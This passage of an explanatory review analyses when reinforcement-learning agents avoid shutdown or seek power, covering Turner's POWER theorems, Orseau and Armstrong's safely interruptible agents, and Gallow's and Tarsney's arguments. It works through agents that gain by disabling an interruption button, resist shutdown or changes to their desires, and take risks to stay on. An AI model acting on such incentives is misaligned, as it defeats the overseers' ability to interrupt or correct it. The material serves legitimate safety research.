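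Turner and Tadepalli give a stronger reply by permuting the inputs of a training process. An analyst can then ask what the process would have produced if the developers had given it a different reward, without assuming that an agent consults its permuted values. Their theorem for multiple permutations also requires every permuted input to stay within an allowed set, which the analyst can restrict to rewards that developers might actually use.

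If developers always gave S the highest reward, any swap that moved that reward to another state would fall outside the plausible set, and the theorem would imply nothing about shutdown avoidance. If they gave little thought to the reward at S, more of the swaps would be plausible. This answers the objection that permutations are irrelevant in principle, but which rewards are plausible and what goals training on them would produce are still empirical questions.

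Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately giving AIs the single final goal of being shut down, a kind of goal that a random draw would rarely produce. They argue that this avoids some dangerous instrumental incentives and creates tripwires for monitoring dangerous capabilities. The known problem is that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this can be overcome.

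### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's remaining objection, premise shifting, applies even if trained agents behave as the theorems predict. The argument for existential risk needs the premise that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument uses shutdown avoidance later, to answer the suggestion that people could switch such agents off. Even if an agent with catastrophic aims would resist shutdown, it doesn't follow that agents tend to have such aims.

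Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to close options off. He cites Dmitri Gallow in response, who argues that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second way is to rely on the claim that agents seek POWER. But POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save whales or benefit humanity.

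Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about gathering resources, and write that they don't yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Their model couldn't show disempowerment, because an ordinary MDP has only one decision-maker. In the five-state example, no state represents what anyone other than the agent can do. To test a claim about disempowerment, an analyst would have to add states that represent other people's options and check whether the agent's best policies reduce them.

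### Interruptions that return control

So far the agent has chosen to enter S. In practice a person would press a button, and the agent might be able to disable it. Suppose the back room is closed and the agent works at W, where an operator has a 1 per cent chance of sending it to S at each step. If S has no exit, the agent's long-run average falls from 3 to 2. If the agent can go straight back to W through H, each round has on average 100 steps at W, one at S and one at H, which gives a long-run average of 303/102 ≈ 2.97.

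With the return arrow, disabling the button still gains the agent 0.03 per step, down from 1 without it. Repeated entries into S lower average reward, although a single entry doesn't. An agent that maximises average reward would therefore still accept any one-time loss of reward to disable the button, so this incentive to resist interruption doesn't depend on a dead end.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of this kind of case, in which a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A robot that learns from this may come to prefer staying inside, although nobody intended the interruptions to be part of its task.

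*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function that decides when to interrupt, a policy that the agent must follow while interrupted, and a number θ between 0 and 1. When the function calls for an interruption, it takes effect with probability θ, which must rise to 1 over time. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it eventually chooses as well as the optimal policy for an agent that is never interrupted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), describes this as acting as though it will never be interrupted again.

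Maximising reward with interruptions included doesn't meet this standard, as a small example shows. With γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where it may be interrupted. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and taking the action is worth 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, taking the action is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account avoids the state where people can interrupt it.

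Whether a learner has this problem depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning updates an action's value using the next action with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. In the workbench example with γ = 0.9, Q-learning would value W at 30, as if nobody ever pressed the button, and would gain nothing by disabling it. Sarsa would value W at about 29.75, so it would gain up to 0.25 by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

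This protection depends on the button working through the agent's policy. If the operator instead carries the machine away, staying at W leads to S 1 per cent of the time in the learner's experience. Q-learning then also arrives at 29.75, and the agent has the same incentive to prevent the removal.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite, communicating MDP with bounded rewards and standard conditions on the learning rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its own policy becomes greedy in the limit. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, also makes the Q-learning result conditional on exploration.

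The original five-state example fails the communicating requirement at S and in the back room. Adding the arrow from S to H would fix only the failure at S. These theorems don't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent that never restarts can't keep exploring. They cover interruptions after which the agent gets control back.

The exploration requirement is also why θ can't start at 1. If every interruption took effect, the agent might never learn what its other actions do in the states where people interrupt it. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about one interruption in 14 after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration in those states.

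Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result that doesn't require a communicating environment. For an idealised, uncomputable agent in any deterministic computable environment, the average shortfall from optimal behaviour tends to zero. But at each step, the agent is compared with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap meets the standard if it does as well as possible inside the trap.

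"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions may also need a different solution. If an agent is switched off at 2 a.m. every night, it should prepare for the shutdown, but it won't if it expects no interruptions.

Ignoring interruptions also discards information. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have specified the reward correctly, but people may press the button because the agent is about to do harm. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and that an agent that considers this may prefer to comply.

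The return arrow strengthens that argument. Suppose an operator asks the agent at W to shut down, and ignoring the request has a probability q of leading to a permanent reward of −10 per step. At γ = 0.9, ignoring it is worth 30 − 117q. Complying is worth 21 if shutdown is permanent and about 27.5 if the agent can return to work with the danger gone. The agent complies when q is above 7.7 per cent if shutdown is permanent, and above 2.2 per cent if it can return. This result depends on the agent's reward including the harm the operator is worried about.

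### The test as a procedure

The test starts with three measurements of the shutdown state in the original graph: the share of reward permutations for which entering it is average-optimal, its POWER at γ = 1, and the loss from entering it under the agent's actual reward and discount factor. Each change below is then made separately to the original graph.

1. Add an arrow from the shutdown state to the state before it. If the share rises to 1 and POWER rises to the level of that earlier state, the missing exit caused the avoidance. The destination matters: an arrow from S to R1 would raise the share only to 3/5 and POWER to 3/4, because the agent still couldn't return to H or W.
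2. Replace that arrow with a restart at a realistic rate. If the loss at the agent's own γ stays close to its original value, the agent has nearly the same incentive as if there were no exit.
3. Remove the exits from an ordinary working state. If its numbers become those of the shutdown state, the result is about dead ends in general and not about being switched off.
4. Replace the shutdown state with a closed region of several states, first with separate rewards and then with one shared reward. If the share rises in the first version and falls back in the second, the conclusion depends on how many different outcomes the agent's goals distinguish after shutdown.
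5. Add a button that other people can press and an action that disables it, with and without a return arrow. Any gain from disabling the button that remains with the return arrow is an incentive to resist interruption that doesn't need a dead end. Check whether the learner treats a press as part of its environment or as a change to its policy.
6. Repeat the count using only rewards that the developers might plausibly choose. If the swaps behind the theorem lead outside that set, the original count is not evidence about the agent they will build.

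## Testing whether the conclusion survives a redescription of the states

The tests in the previous section changed the environment, for example by letting the machine restart. An analyst can also leave the environment alone and change only its description, by putting more or less detail into each state. Some conclusions about shutdown change with the description, although they should hold because the machine and its surroundings are the same. They change mainly because a new description also alters which rewards the analyst counts.

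### States that record the past

Suppose each state of the five-state example also includes the time on a clock. An agent that goes from H to W and back returns to H two steps later, so it is at a different node of the new graph. No node can recur, because the clock never shows an earlier time. Every move is now irreversible on the graph, and H and W no longer share a component, although the agent can still move between them repeatedly.

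If we add only a clock to the state, different routes can still lead to the same state. For example, the agent is at W at step 2 whether it goes to W and stays there or waits at H for one step and then goes to W. If the state also records every action so far, different routes always lead to different states, so the graph is a tree. For a run of fixed length, we can let the agent stay forever in the last state it reaches, and the only cycles are then the loops from each final state to itself.

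A forum user who writes as Ofer used a redescription of the states to object to POWER, the average of the best attainable value over many reward functions. Suppose the agent is a student who keeps a blog that nobody reads, describing every action they take, and the analyst includes the blog in the state. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the graph becomes a tree with equally many branches at every node. Ofer argued that if rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, every state then has the same POWER. Including the blog therefore seems to remove any incentive to avoid shutdown, even though the blog affects nothing.

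(In a finite tree the equality holds only between nodes at the same depth, because nodes near the tips have fewer tips ahead of them. The options at any one choice are always at the same depth, so this doesn't weaken the objection.)

Ofer also thought realistic environments might have this structure without any blog. If the state lists the position of every atom, two different sequences of actions will almost always leave the atoms in different places.

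### Three moves from the hub

The original example, with no exit from S, shows how much the description matters. The agent makes three moves from H and then stops. Its utility could depend on its final state, the whole sequence of states, or the sequence of actions. For the sequence of actions, we give every state four actions, some of which have the same effect. In S, all four leave the machine off. If the utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

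| Utility attaches to | Possible outcomes | Outcomes available after going to S first | Share of cases in which S is an optimal first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final state | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Sequence of states | 20 | 1 | 1/20 |
| Action log | 64 | 16 | 1/4 |

Of the 20 state sequences, 9 begin with a step spent at H, 6 with W, 4 with R1 and 1 with S. In the action log, each of the four first moves has 16 continuations, so none has an advantage. The final-state figure is 1/5, the same as for state rewards and average reward.

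POWER follows the same pattern. With utilities uniform between 0 and 1 and γ = 1, POWER computed over sequences of states is 9/10 after staying at H, 6/7 after W, 4/5 after R1 and 1/2 after S. With the action log, it is 16/17 after all four.

Longer runs widen the gap. With ten moves there are 4,352 state sequences, and still only one begins with S. The shares for final states and action logs remain at 1/5 and 1/4.

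The figure of 1/20 covers only immediate shutdown. Four of the 20 sequences end in S, so the agent shuts down by the end of the run in a fifth of cases. With ten moves, it almost never shuts down at once, but it still shuts down by the end in 2/17 of cases, or about 12 per cent. Most of the extra avoidance therefore consists of delaying shutdown. A graph that merges all routes to S treats early and late shutdown as one outcome, while a tree counts them separately.

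A share of 1/4 also doesn't mean that the agent is willing to shut down. The agent does something else in three cases out of four simply because there are three other moves.

The contrast between 1/20 and 1/4 comes largely from the buttons that do nothing at S. Suppose the log stops when the machine goes off, while every other state keeps its four actions. Then only one of the 46 possible logs begins with S, and the share falls to about 2 per cent. Ofer's objection therefore holds only if the log keeps recording different choices after shutdown and the goals depend on those differences.

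### Encodings and duplicated states

Turner replied that the analyst isn't free to choose the description. An agent's policy takes some input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and produces some output, such as a number that software sends to a motor. The agent's engineers decide how to encode both. If the next input depends only on the current input and output, these encodings and the dynamics of the environment determine the whole graph. The blog then belongs in the state only if the agent's input contains it.

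The same reply applies to duplicated states. In Pac-Man, someone might claim that the "game over" screen after a collision with the red ghost is five googolplex identical-looking states. Turner accepted that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately, because dying would lead to so many outcomes. But this is a checkable claim about the agent's encoding, and it is false.

Duplicating a state can raise or lower the chance that entering it is optimal, depending on whether the agent can choose among the copies. Suppose S consists of ten storage slots, each with its own reward. If the agent can choose its slot, entering S is average-optimal 71 per cent of the time, as with the ten sleep states. If chance assigns the slot, the agent can expect only the average of the ten rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, that average beats all four alternatives in only about 7.5 per cent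 of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a single S.

Another participant objected that somebody still has to choose the encoding. If Pac-Man had only three states (the ghost, the start, and living happily ever after), surviving would offer no more options than dying. Turner answered that this is a choice about which agent to build, so the prediction should start from what people are likely to build. Turner also thought it plausible that the encoding would rarely change the prediction much, but did not claim that this was so.

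This reply covers copies that exist only in the analyst's notes, not agents whose input actually records their past. Ofer's example was a chatbot salesperson whose state is the entire text of the conversation. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, nothing the customer does can reduce the number of strings the chatbot can still produce. Turner agreed that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in that model, and said this was the correct answer for goals about strings of text.

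### Which rewards should the analyst count?

The two agreed on the arithmetic of the tree. They disagreed about which reward functions the analyst should put on it.

Turner pointed out that the original rewards can be carried over to the larger graph, where they depend on where the agent is and ignore the log. In the three-move example, the tree has 64 tips, but these rewards distinguish only five kinds, and S is again an optimal first move for 24 of the 120 permutations. The tendency disappears only if the analyst gives every tip its own independent reward. Most such reward functions assign very different values to runs that differ only in what the agent pressed.

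Rewards on action logs can make any behaviour optimal, because for any sequence of actions, a reward function can assign 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Turner saw no reason to expect agents with arbitrary goals of this sort to have anything in common.

Ofer argued instead that adding a logger that influences nothing shouldn't overturn the claim that most agents would seek power, so a measure under which it does must be missing something. Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by the chance that some AI system will pursue it, with more weight on functions that are simple to specify. Few simple functions depend on a long record of actions, so the logger would then make little difference.

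Turner accepted that real goals are structured and expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice. POWER can use a distribution that favours simple rewards as easily as any other. But Turner doubted that favouring simple rewards would have exactly the effect Ofer wanted, since some rewards defined over the log are simple too.

Ofer and Turner also disagreed about whether the logger is special. Ofer compared it with a security camera whose recording is part of the state. Turner objected that a camera stops capturing the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined logger keeps recording them. Ofer replied that the robot could be imagined as sealed in a box, still choosing actions that affect nothing outside. In the five-state example, there are 64 logs if recording continues after the agent is destroyed and 46 if it stops.

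The disagreement was still about which distribution over rewards is relevant. Turner's reply about encodings can't settle it, because an encoding determines which goals an agent could have, not how likely each one is. The narrower question of shutdown depends on whether the agent's goals distinguish between the choices it would have made while switched off. Few goals that people would deliberately give a machine do that, which favours the count taken over states or observations. But this is an assumption about goals that can't be derived from the graph.

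### Flipping pixels

Turner later compared these cases in a purpose-built environment. An agent sees a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step of a 50-step episode. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the camera shows.

With a four-pixel image and three flips, dying leaves one possible sequence of images, while each of the other first moves leaves 16. With fifty flips, the 16 becomes 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If utility depends on the sequence of observations, the earlier swap argument works with every sequence available after flipping pixel 2, so almost every permutation of any such utility function makes flipping pixel 2 at least as good as dying.

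State rewards give a weaker result. For an agent that maximises average reward in this environment, only the final image matters. A four-pixel screen has just 16 possible final images, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the episode as the number of sequences does. (Because the agent flips exactly one pixel at each step, it can reach only half of these images at any given time.)

If utility depends on actions as well as observations, the dead agent's choices count as different outcomes even though they have no effect. Every first move then has equally many continuations, and Turner described the typical optimal behaviour as random twitching. Turner judged instrumental convergence to be strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for state rewards and nonexistent for utilities over action-observation histories. A randomly chosen utility function over observations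 might therefore be far more dangerous in the theoretical agent AIXI than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner.

The ranking depends on treating all functions of each kind as equally relevant. An ordinary reward function is itself a utility function over observation histories, one whose value is a sum over time. Moving from states to histories adds an enormous number of goals whose value isn't such a sum, and these produce the stronger result. So the ranking doesn't show that rewriting an agent's ordinary reward as a function of histories makes the agent more averse to shutdown.

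Turner added that time-reversible dynamics under full observation are essentially the action-history case. If the present state fixes the entire past, every sequence of actions leads to its own state. This requires reversibility in the physicist's sense, and being able to undo each action isn't enough. The pixel agent can undo any flip, but flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image alone doesn't determine which flips came before it.

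Reversible dynamics no longer remove the tendency when the agent can't observe the full state. The motion of air molecules might preserve traces of everything a disabled agent does, while its camera shows the same picture throughout. Utilities over what the camera shows would then still favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli also stress that the real world isn't fully observable, so a result that needed full observation would have limited use.

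### Gallow's three biases

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what instrumental rationality alone implies about an agent whose desires are unknown. Gallow gives each possible world a number for how much the agent desires it, and draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean.

The distinction between "small world" and "grand world" decisions is the same as the one between final states and histories. Two acts can lead to the same world in a small world decision, but not in a grand world decision, because small worlds leave out some relevant information, including which act the agent chose. Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about what they do on the way to a result. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

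When there is only one choice to make, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, whatever those acts do. It is therefore as likely to prefer being shut down as carrying on, if no further decisions follow. With more than two acts, one act can be more likely than another to be the best, but in a grand-world decision each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The share of 1/20 for S is consistent with this bound because the agent there is choosing among 20 plans, not four acts.

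One of the three biases Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an average of their values, which is usually less extreme than the value of a single certain result and so is less often the highest. This is why the randomly assigned storage slots become less likely to be chosen. Gallow proves that, for normally distributed desires, the chance of choosing an act rises with the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities, if the other acts stay the same.

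This bias need not favour survival. Gallow suggests that if an agent is novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

In many decisions, the agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it two possible worlds, while changing them gives it one. If the values of these three worlds come from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is best in two-thirds of cases.

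The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If it commits to a complete plan at the start, it usually waits, because most plans begin that way. It also usually waits if it reconsiders each day, because it compares today's prize with the best of the later ones. The same bias produces the low share for S in the tree of state sequences.

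However, an option that leaves an agent with more choices can also make it less likely to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. In a game of at most ten rounds, one plan takes the safe option immediately and ten begin by pulling the trigger. An agent with random desires is therefore more likely to play than to take the safe option.

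Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. This fairly limits the counting argument, but it doesn't remove the tendency in the five-state example, where staying on allows several later choices and going to S allows none.

### Tarsney's degrees of power

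Tarsney also works with finite decision trees and gives a more exact account of when one branch offers more power than another. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about by choosing a strategy. A "random agent" is again one whose utilities favour no outcome in advance.

| Relation between branches A and B | Condition | How a random agent chooses |
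| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside the set that A offers | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and more | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's set | More likely to choose A |

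Tarsney calls the three strengths of prediction strict, absolute and weak instrumental convergence. Each must hold for every utility distribution that meets the conditions for a random agent.

In the three-move example, suppose only the final state matters. An agent that spends its first move at H can still end in any of the five states, including S. Staying at H is therefore superior to S by inclusion. It isn't superior by interiority, because S leads to one result with certainty, and that result lies on the edge of the set of lotteries. An agent that likes S best is indifferent between shutting down now and later.

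A little uncertainty about what follows shutdown removes that indifference. Suppose other people might restart or move the machine, so each of the five final states is possible after shutdown. The lottery after S then lies strictly inside the set of lotteries available from H. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes prefers to stay at H, even one that most wants to end up in S, since it can go there on the last move. This assumes that the agent keeps full control while it is running.

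Such an agent will also take risks to stay on. If each of the example's final rewards (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5) were equally likely after shutdown, shutdown would be worth 2.2 on average. An agent that could secure 5 by staying on would accept up to a 56 per cent chance of ending with 0 instead.

These stronger relations hold only when outcomes are defined without the route taken to reach them. If utility attaches to sequences of states, "off from the start" and "off at the last moment" are different outcomes, and no branch contains any outcome from another. Inclusion and both forms of interiority then never apply to rival moves. Permuted inclusion still does, but it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger branch. (In this example the count supports a stronger result, since nine sequences are available after staying at H and one after S.) Tarsney's argument that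 survival beats destruction has the same limit.

Tarsney leaves open how to treat preferences about the agent's own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. An agent with a strong enough aversion could turn down any amount of power, so no prediction would be certain. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect aversion than attraction, and the weaker tendencies might still hold.

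Tarsney proves that power can't rank every pair of options, even when the description of an outcome leaves out the route to it. The proof compares two branches, each with the same five possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other four equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the others. An agent that finds four outcomes excellent and one terrible gets an expected value of 1 from the first branch and 6/7 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/4 from the first and 3/7 from the second. Which branch more agents prefer therefore depends on how common each type of agent is.

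This difficulty fades as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation has higher expected utility than absolute power, whatever the agent wants, and by continuity near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect a very good outcome or stand to lose a lot by trying. It is much less predictive for an agent among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet life.

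### Which results need cycles

Gallow's three biases and Tarsney's four relations need only single choices and finite trees, without cycles. Turner and colleagues use cycles in their theorem about average reward, but a tree with loops at its tips also fits that theorem.

The exit test from the previous section also works without cycles. Adding an arrow from S to H and repeating the three-move counts gives the following shares of cases in which S is an optimal first move.

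| Utility attaches to | S has no exit | S leads back to H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward over an endless run | 1/5 | 1 |
| Final state after three moves | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Sequence of states over three moves | 1/20 | 3/13 |
| Action log over three moves | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only the rise to 1 requires an endless run, because a detour through S then doesn't lower the average. If the run lasts three moves, the detour uses up time, so an agent that begins with S can no longer reach R2. S is then exactly as good a first move as W, both for final states and for sequences of states. With the action log, the new exit changes nothing, because the log already recorded the machine's choices while off as if they made a difference.

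## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a known graph. An agent that has to learn the graph must try moves whose results it can't predict, and in the five-state example one of those moves shuts it down permanently. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to states it has left.

### Regret and the diameter

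Regret is how much less reward an agent collects over a period than a reference policy would. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) compare the learner with an agent that earns the best average reward, ρ*, at every step. The learner's total regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the reward it has collected. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step tends to zero.

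"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" bounds the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2 in terms of the MDP's diameter, D. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. UCRL2 follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable estimates its data allow. After T steps, its regret is at most of order D|S|√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions in each. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(D|S||A|T).

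For H and W alone, D is 1. If we add arrows from S to H and from R1 to H, the longest trips in the full example take three moves, such as R2 to R1 to H to W, so D is 3. If the machine instead restarts from S with probability 0.001 per step, the trip from S to R2 takes 1,002 steps on average. If S has no exit, no policy can get from S to H, so D is infinite and the bound gives no information. A single trap anywhere in the environment makes D infinite, and so does the back room without its exit, although it isn't a trap.

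A slow exit weakens the guarantee too. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives UCRL2's regret bound, with constants, as 34D|S|√(|A|T log(T/δ)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T steps can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. For five states, four actions and δ = 0.05, that takes about 21 million steps when D is 3 and 3.7 trillion when D is 1,002. UCRL2 may learn much faster in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

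*REGAL* (2012) extends the guarantee to weakly communicating MDPs and replaces D with the bias span, which is smaller. The bias span is the most that an optimal agent can lose in total by starting in one state instead of another. For H and W, with rewards divided by 3, it is 2/3. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that when the diameter is infinite, no efficient algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without knowing the bias span. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes a finite diameter, and one of its bounds grows with D³. None of these results covers a trap that the agent can enter.

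### Two untried doors

No algorithm could do without the assumption entirely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't come back through either.

Suppose the left door is the good one in world A and the right door is the good one in world B. Until the agent opens a door, it observes the same things in both worlds, so under a given policy it opens the left door first with the same probability p in both, and the right door first with the same probability q. The sum p + q is at most 1, and it is less than 1 if the agent might wait forever. In world A the agent loses at least a share 1 − p of the attainable reward, and in world B at least 1 − q. The losses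 add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half.

With two doors, tossing a fair coin straight away guarantees exactly half the attainable reward on average, and no policy can guarantee more. With n doors, only one of them good, there is always some door that the agent opens with probability at most 1/n. If that is the good door, the agent loses at least 1 − 1/n of the attainable reward on average. More time doesn't help, because the agent can only find out whether a door is good by opening it, which it can't undo.

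A reliable reward elsewhere can limit the agent's regret. Suppose the agent in the five-state example can't tell the door to S from the door to the back room. If it settles at W, it gets 3 per step, which is 2 less than the best average in either world. If it picks a door by tossing a coin, it gets either 5 or 2 per step, for an expected regret of 1.5 per step. If W paid 4, settling there would be better, with a regret of 1 per step. In each case, total regret grows in proportion to T.

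*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to obtain regret bounds despite this problem. One is to assume that there are no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the agent after each one or compare it only with the best it could do from its present position. By that last standard, an agent in S has no regret, because 2 per step is the best available there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

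### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to keep a way home while it explores. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, but it assigns a probability to each possible one. Someone may recall it at any time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would get the agent home from wherever the recall finds it, with probability at least δ. This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the MDP.

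They give counterexamples to three simpler definitions:

- Labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same action a different number of times.
- It isn't enough that every possible MDP contains some way home. If the way back is up in one and left in another, an agent that can't tell them apart may take the wrong one.
- Averaging over the possible MDPs can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a ledge is low enough to climb back up. In the averaged model each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality the ledge is either low enough or it isn't, and the chance of getting home stays at 80 per cent however often the agent tries.

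Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition holds if at least one of three variables has the value the condition specifies for it. In their environment, the way home passes through one gate for each condition, and the agent's belief covers all assignments. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.

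Their practical method therefore uses the averaged model, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each move. If a move either always works or never does, and p is the probability that it works, the penalty for each attempt is 2p(1 − p). In the averaged model, the agent at the ledge needs 1/p attempts on average, so the penalties add up to 2(1 − p) = 0.4. Its estimated chance of getting home is then 0.6, below the true 0.8. They prove that this kind of estimate is never too high, but it can be too low, so the method may reject safe policies.

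The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. From each state, find the return policy with the highest estimated chance of getting home. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward, with a bonus for little-known moves, while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. Linear programming can solve this.
3. Take one step, update the belief and plan again.

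Each new plan uses the agent's current position as home, so δ limits the risk in each plan but not over the whole run. Small risks can add up over thousands of steps.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. They divided the area into squares 20 metres wide. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

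| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover with δ = 0.98 learned more than twice as much. More caution still reduced learning, since the rover with δ = 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one with 0.98. At δ = 1, safe exploration wasn't possible. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with δ = 0.98. These figures come from a single area, so the best δ could be quite different elsewhere.

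Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider an agent that knows the graph but not which states are safe. It starts with a small set of states it knows to be safe, and uses measurements there to predict the safety of similar states. It adds a state to the set only if the prediction clears a threshold with a margin for error, and only if it can both reach the state and return from it without passing through unsafe states. As it takes more measurements, the set can grow. (An agent that doesn't know the graph can instead learn to estimate which moves it can undo, and designers can also penalise an agent for losing access to states.)

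Requiring a way back excludes good one-way moves as well as bad ones. In the five-state example, an agent following this rule would never leave H and W, even if it knew that all five states were safe. It would avoid S, but it would also give up the back room and earn 3 per step instead of 5.

### What a curious agent risks

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that the problem appears even without a finite graph or a demand for low regret. The paper covers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including ones that change over time and never repeat a state. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, the value of its policy converges to the best value attainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time.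 Both are easier to achieve than low regret, because past mistakes don't count against the agent.

The main theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, in the true environment, the agent can't attain a value approaching 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. Under it, any event is certain either to happen or to become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it is inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

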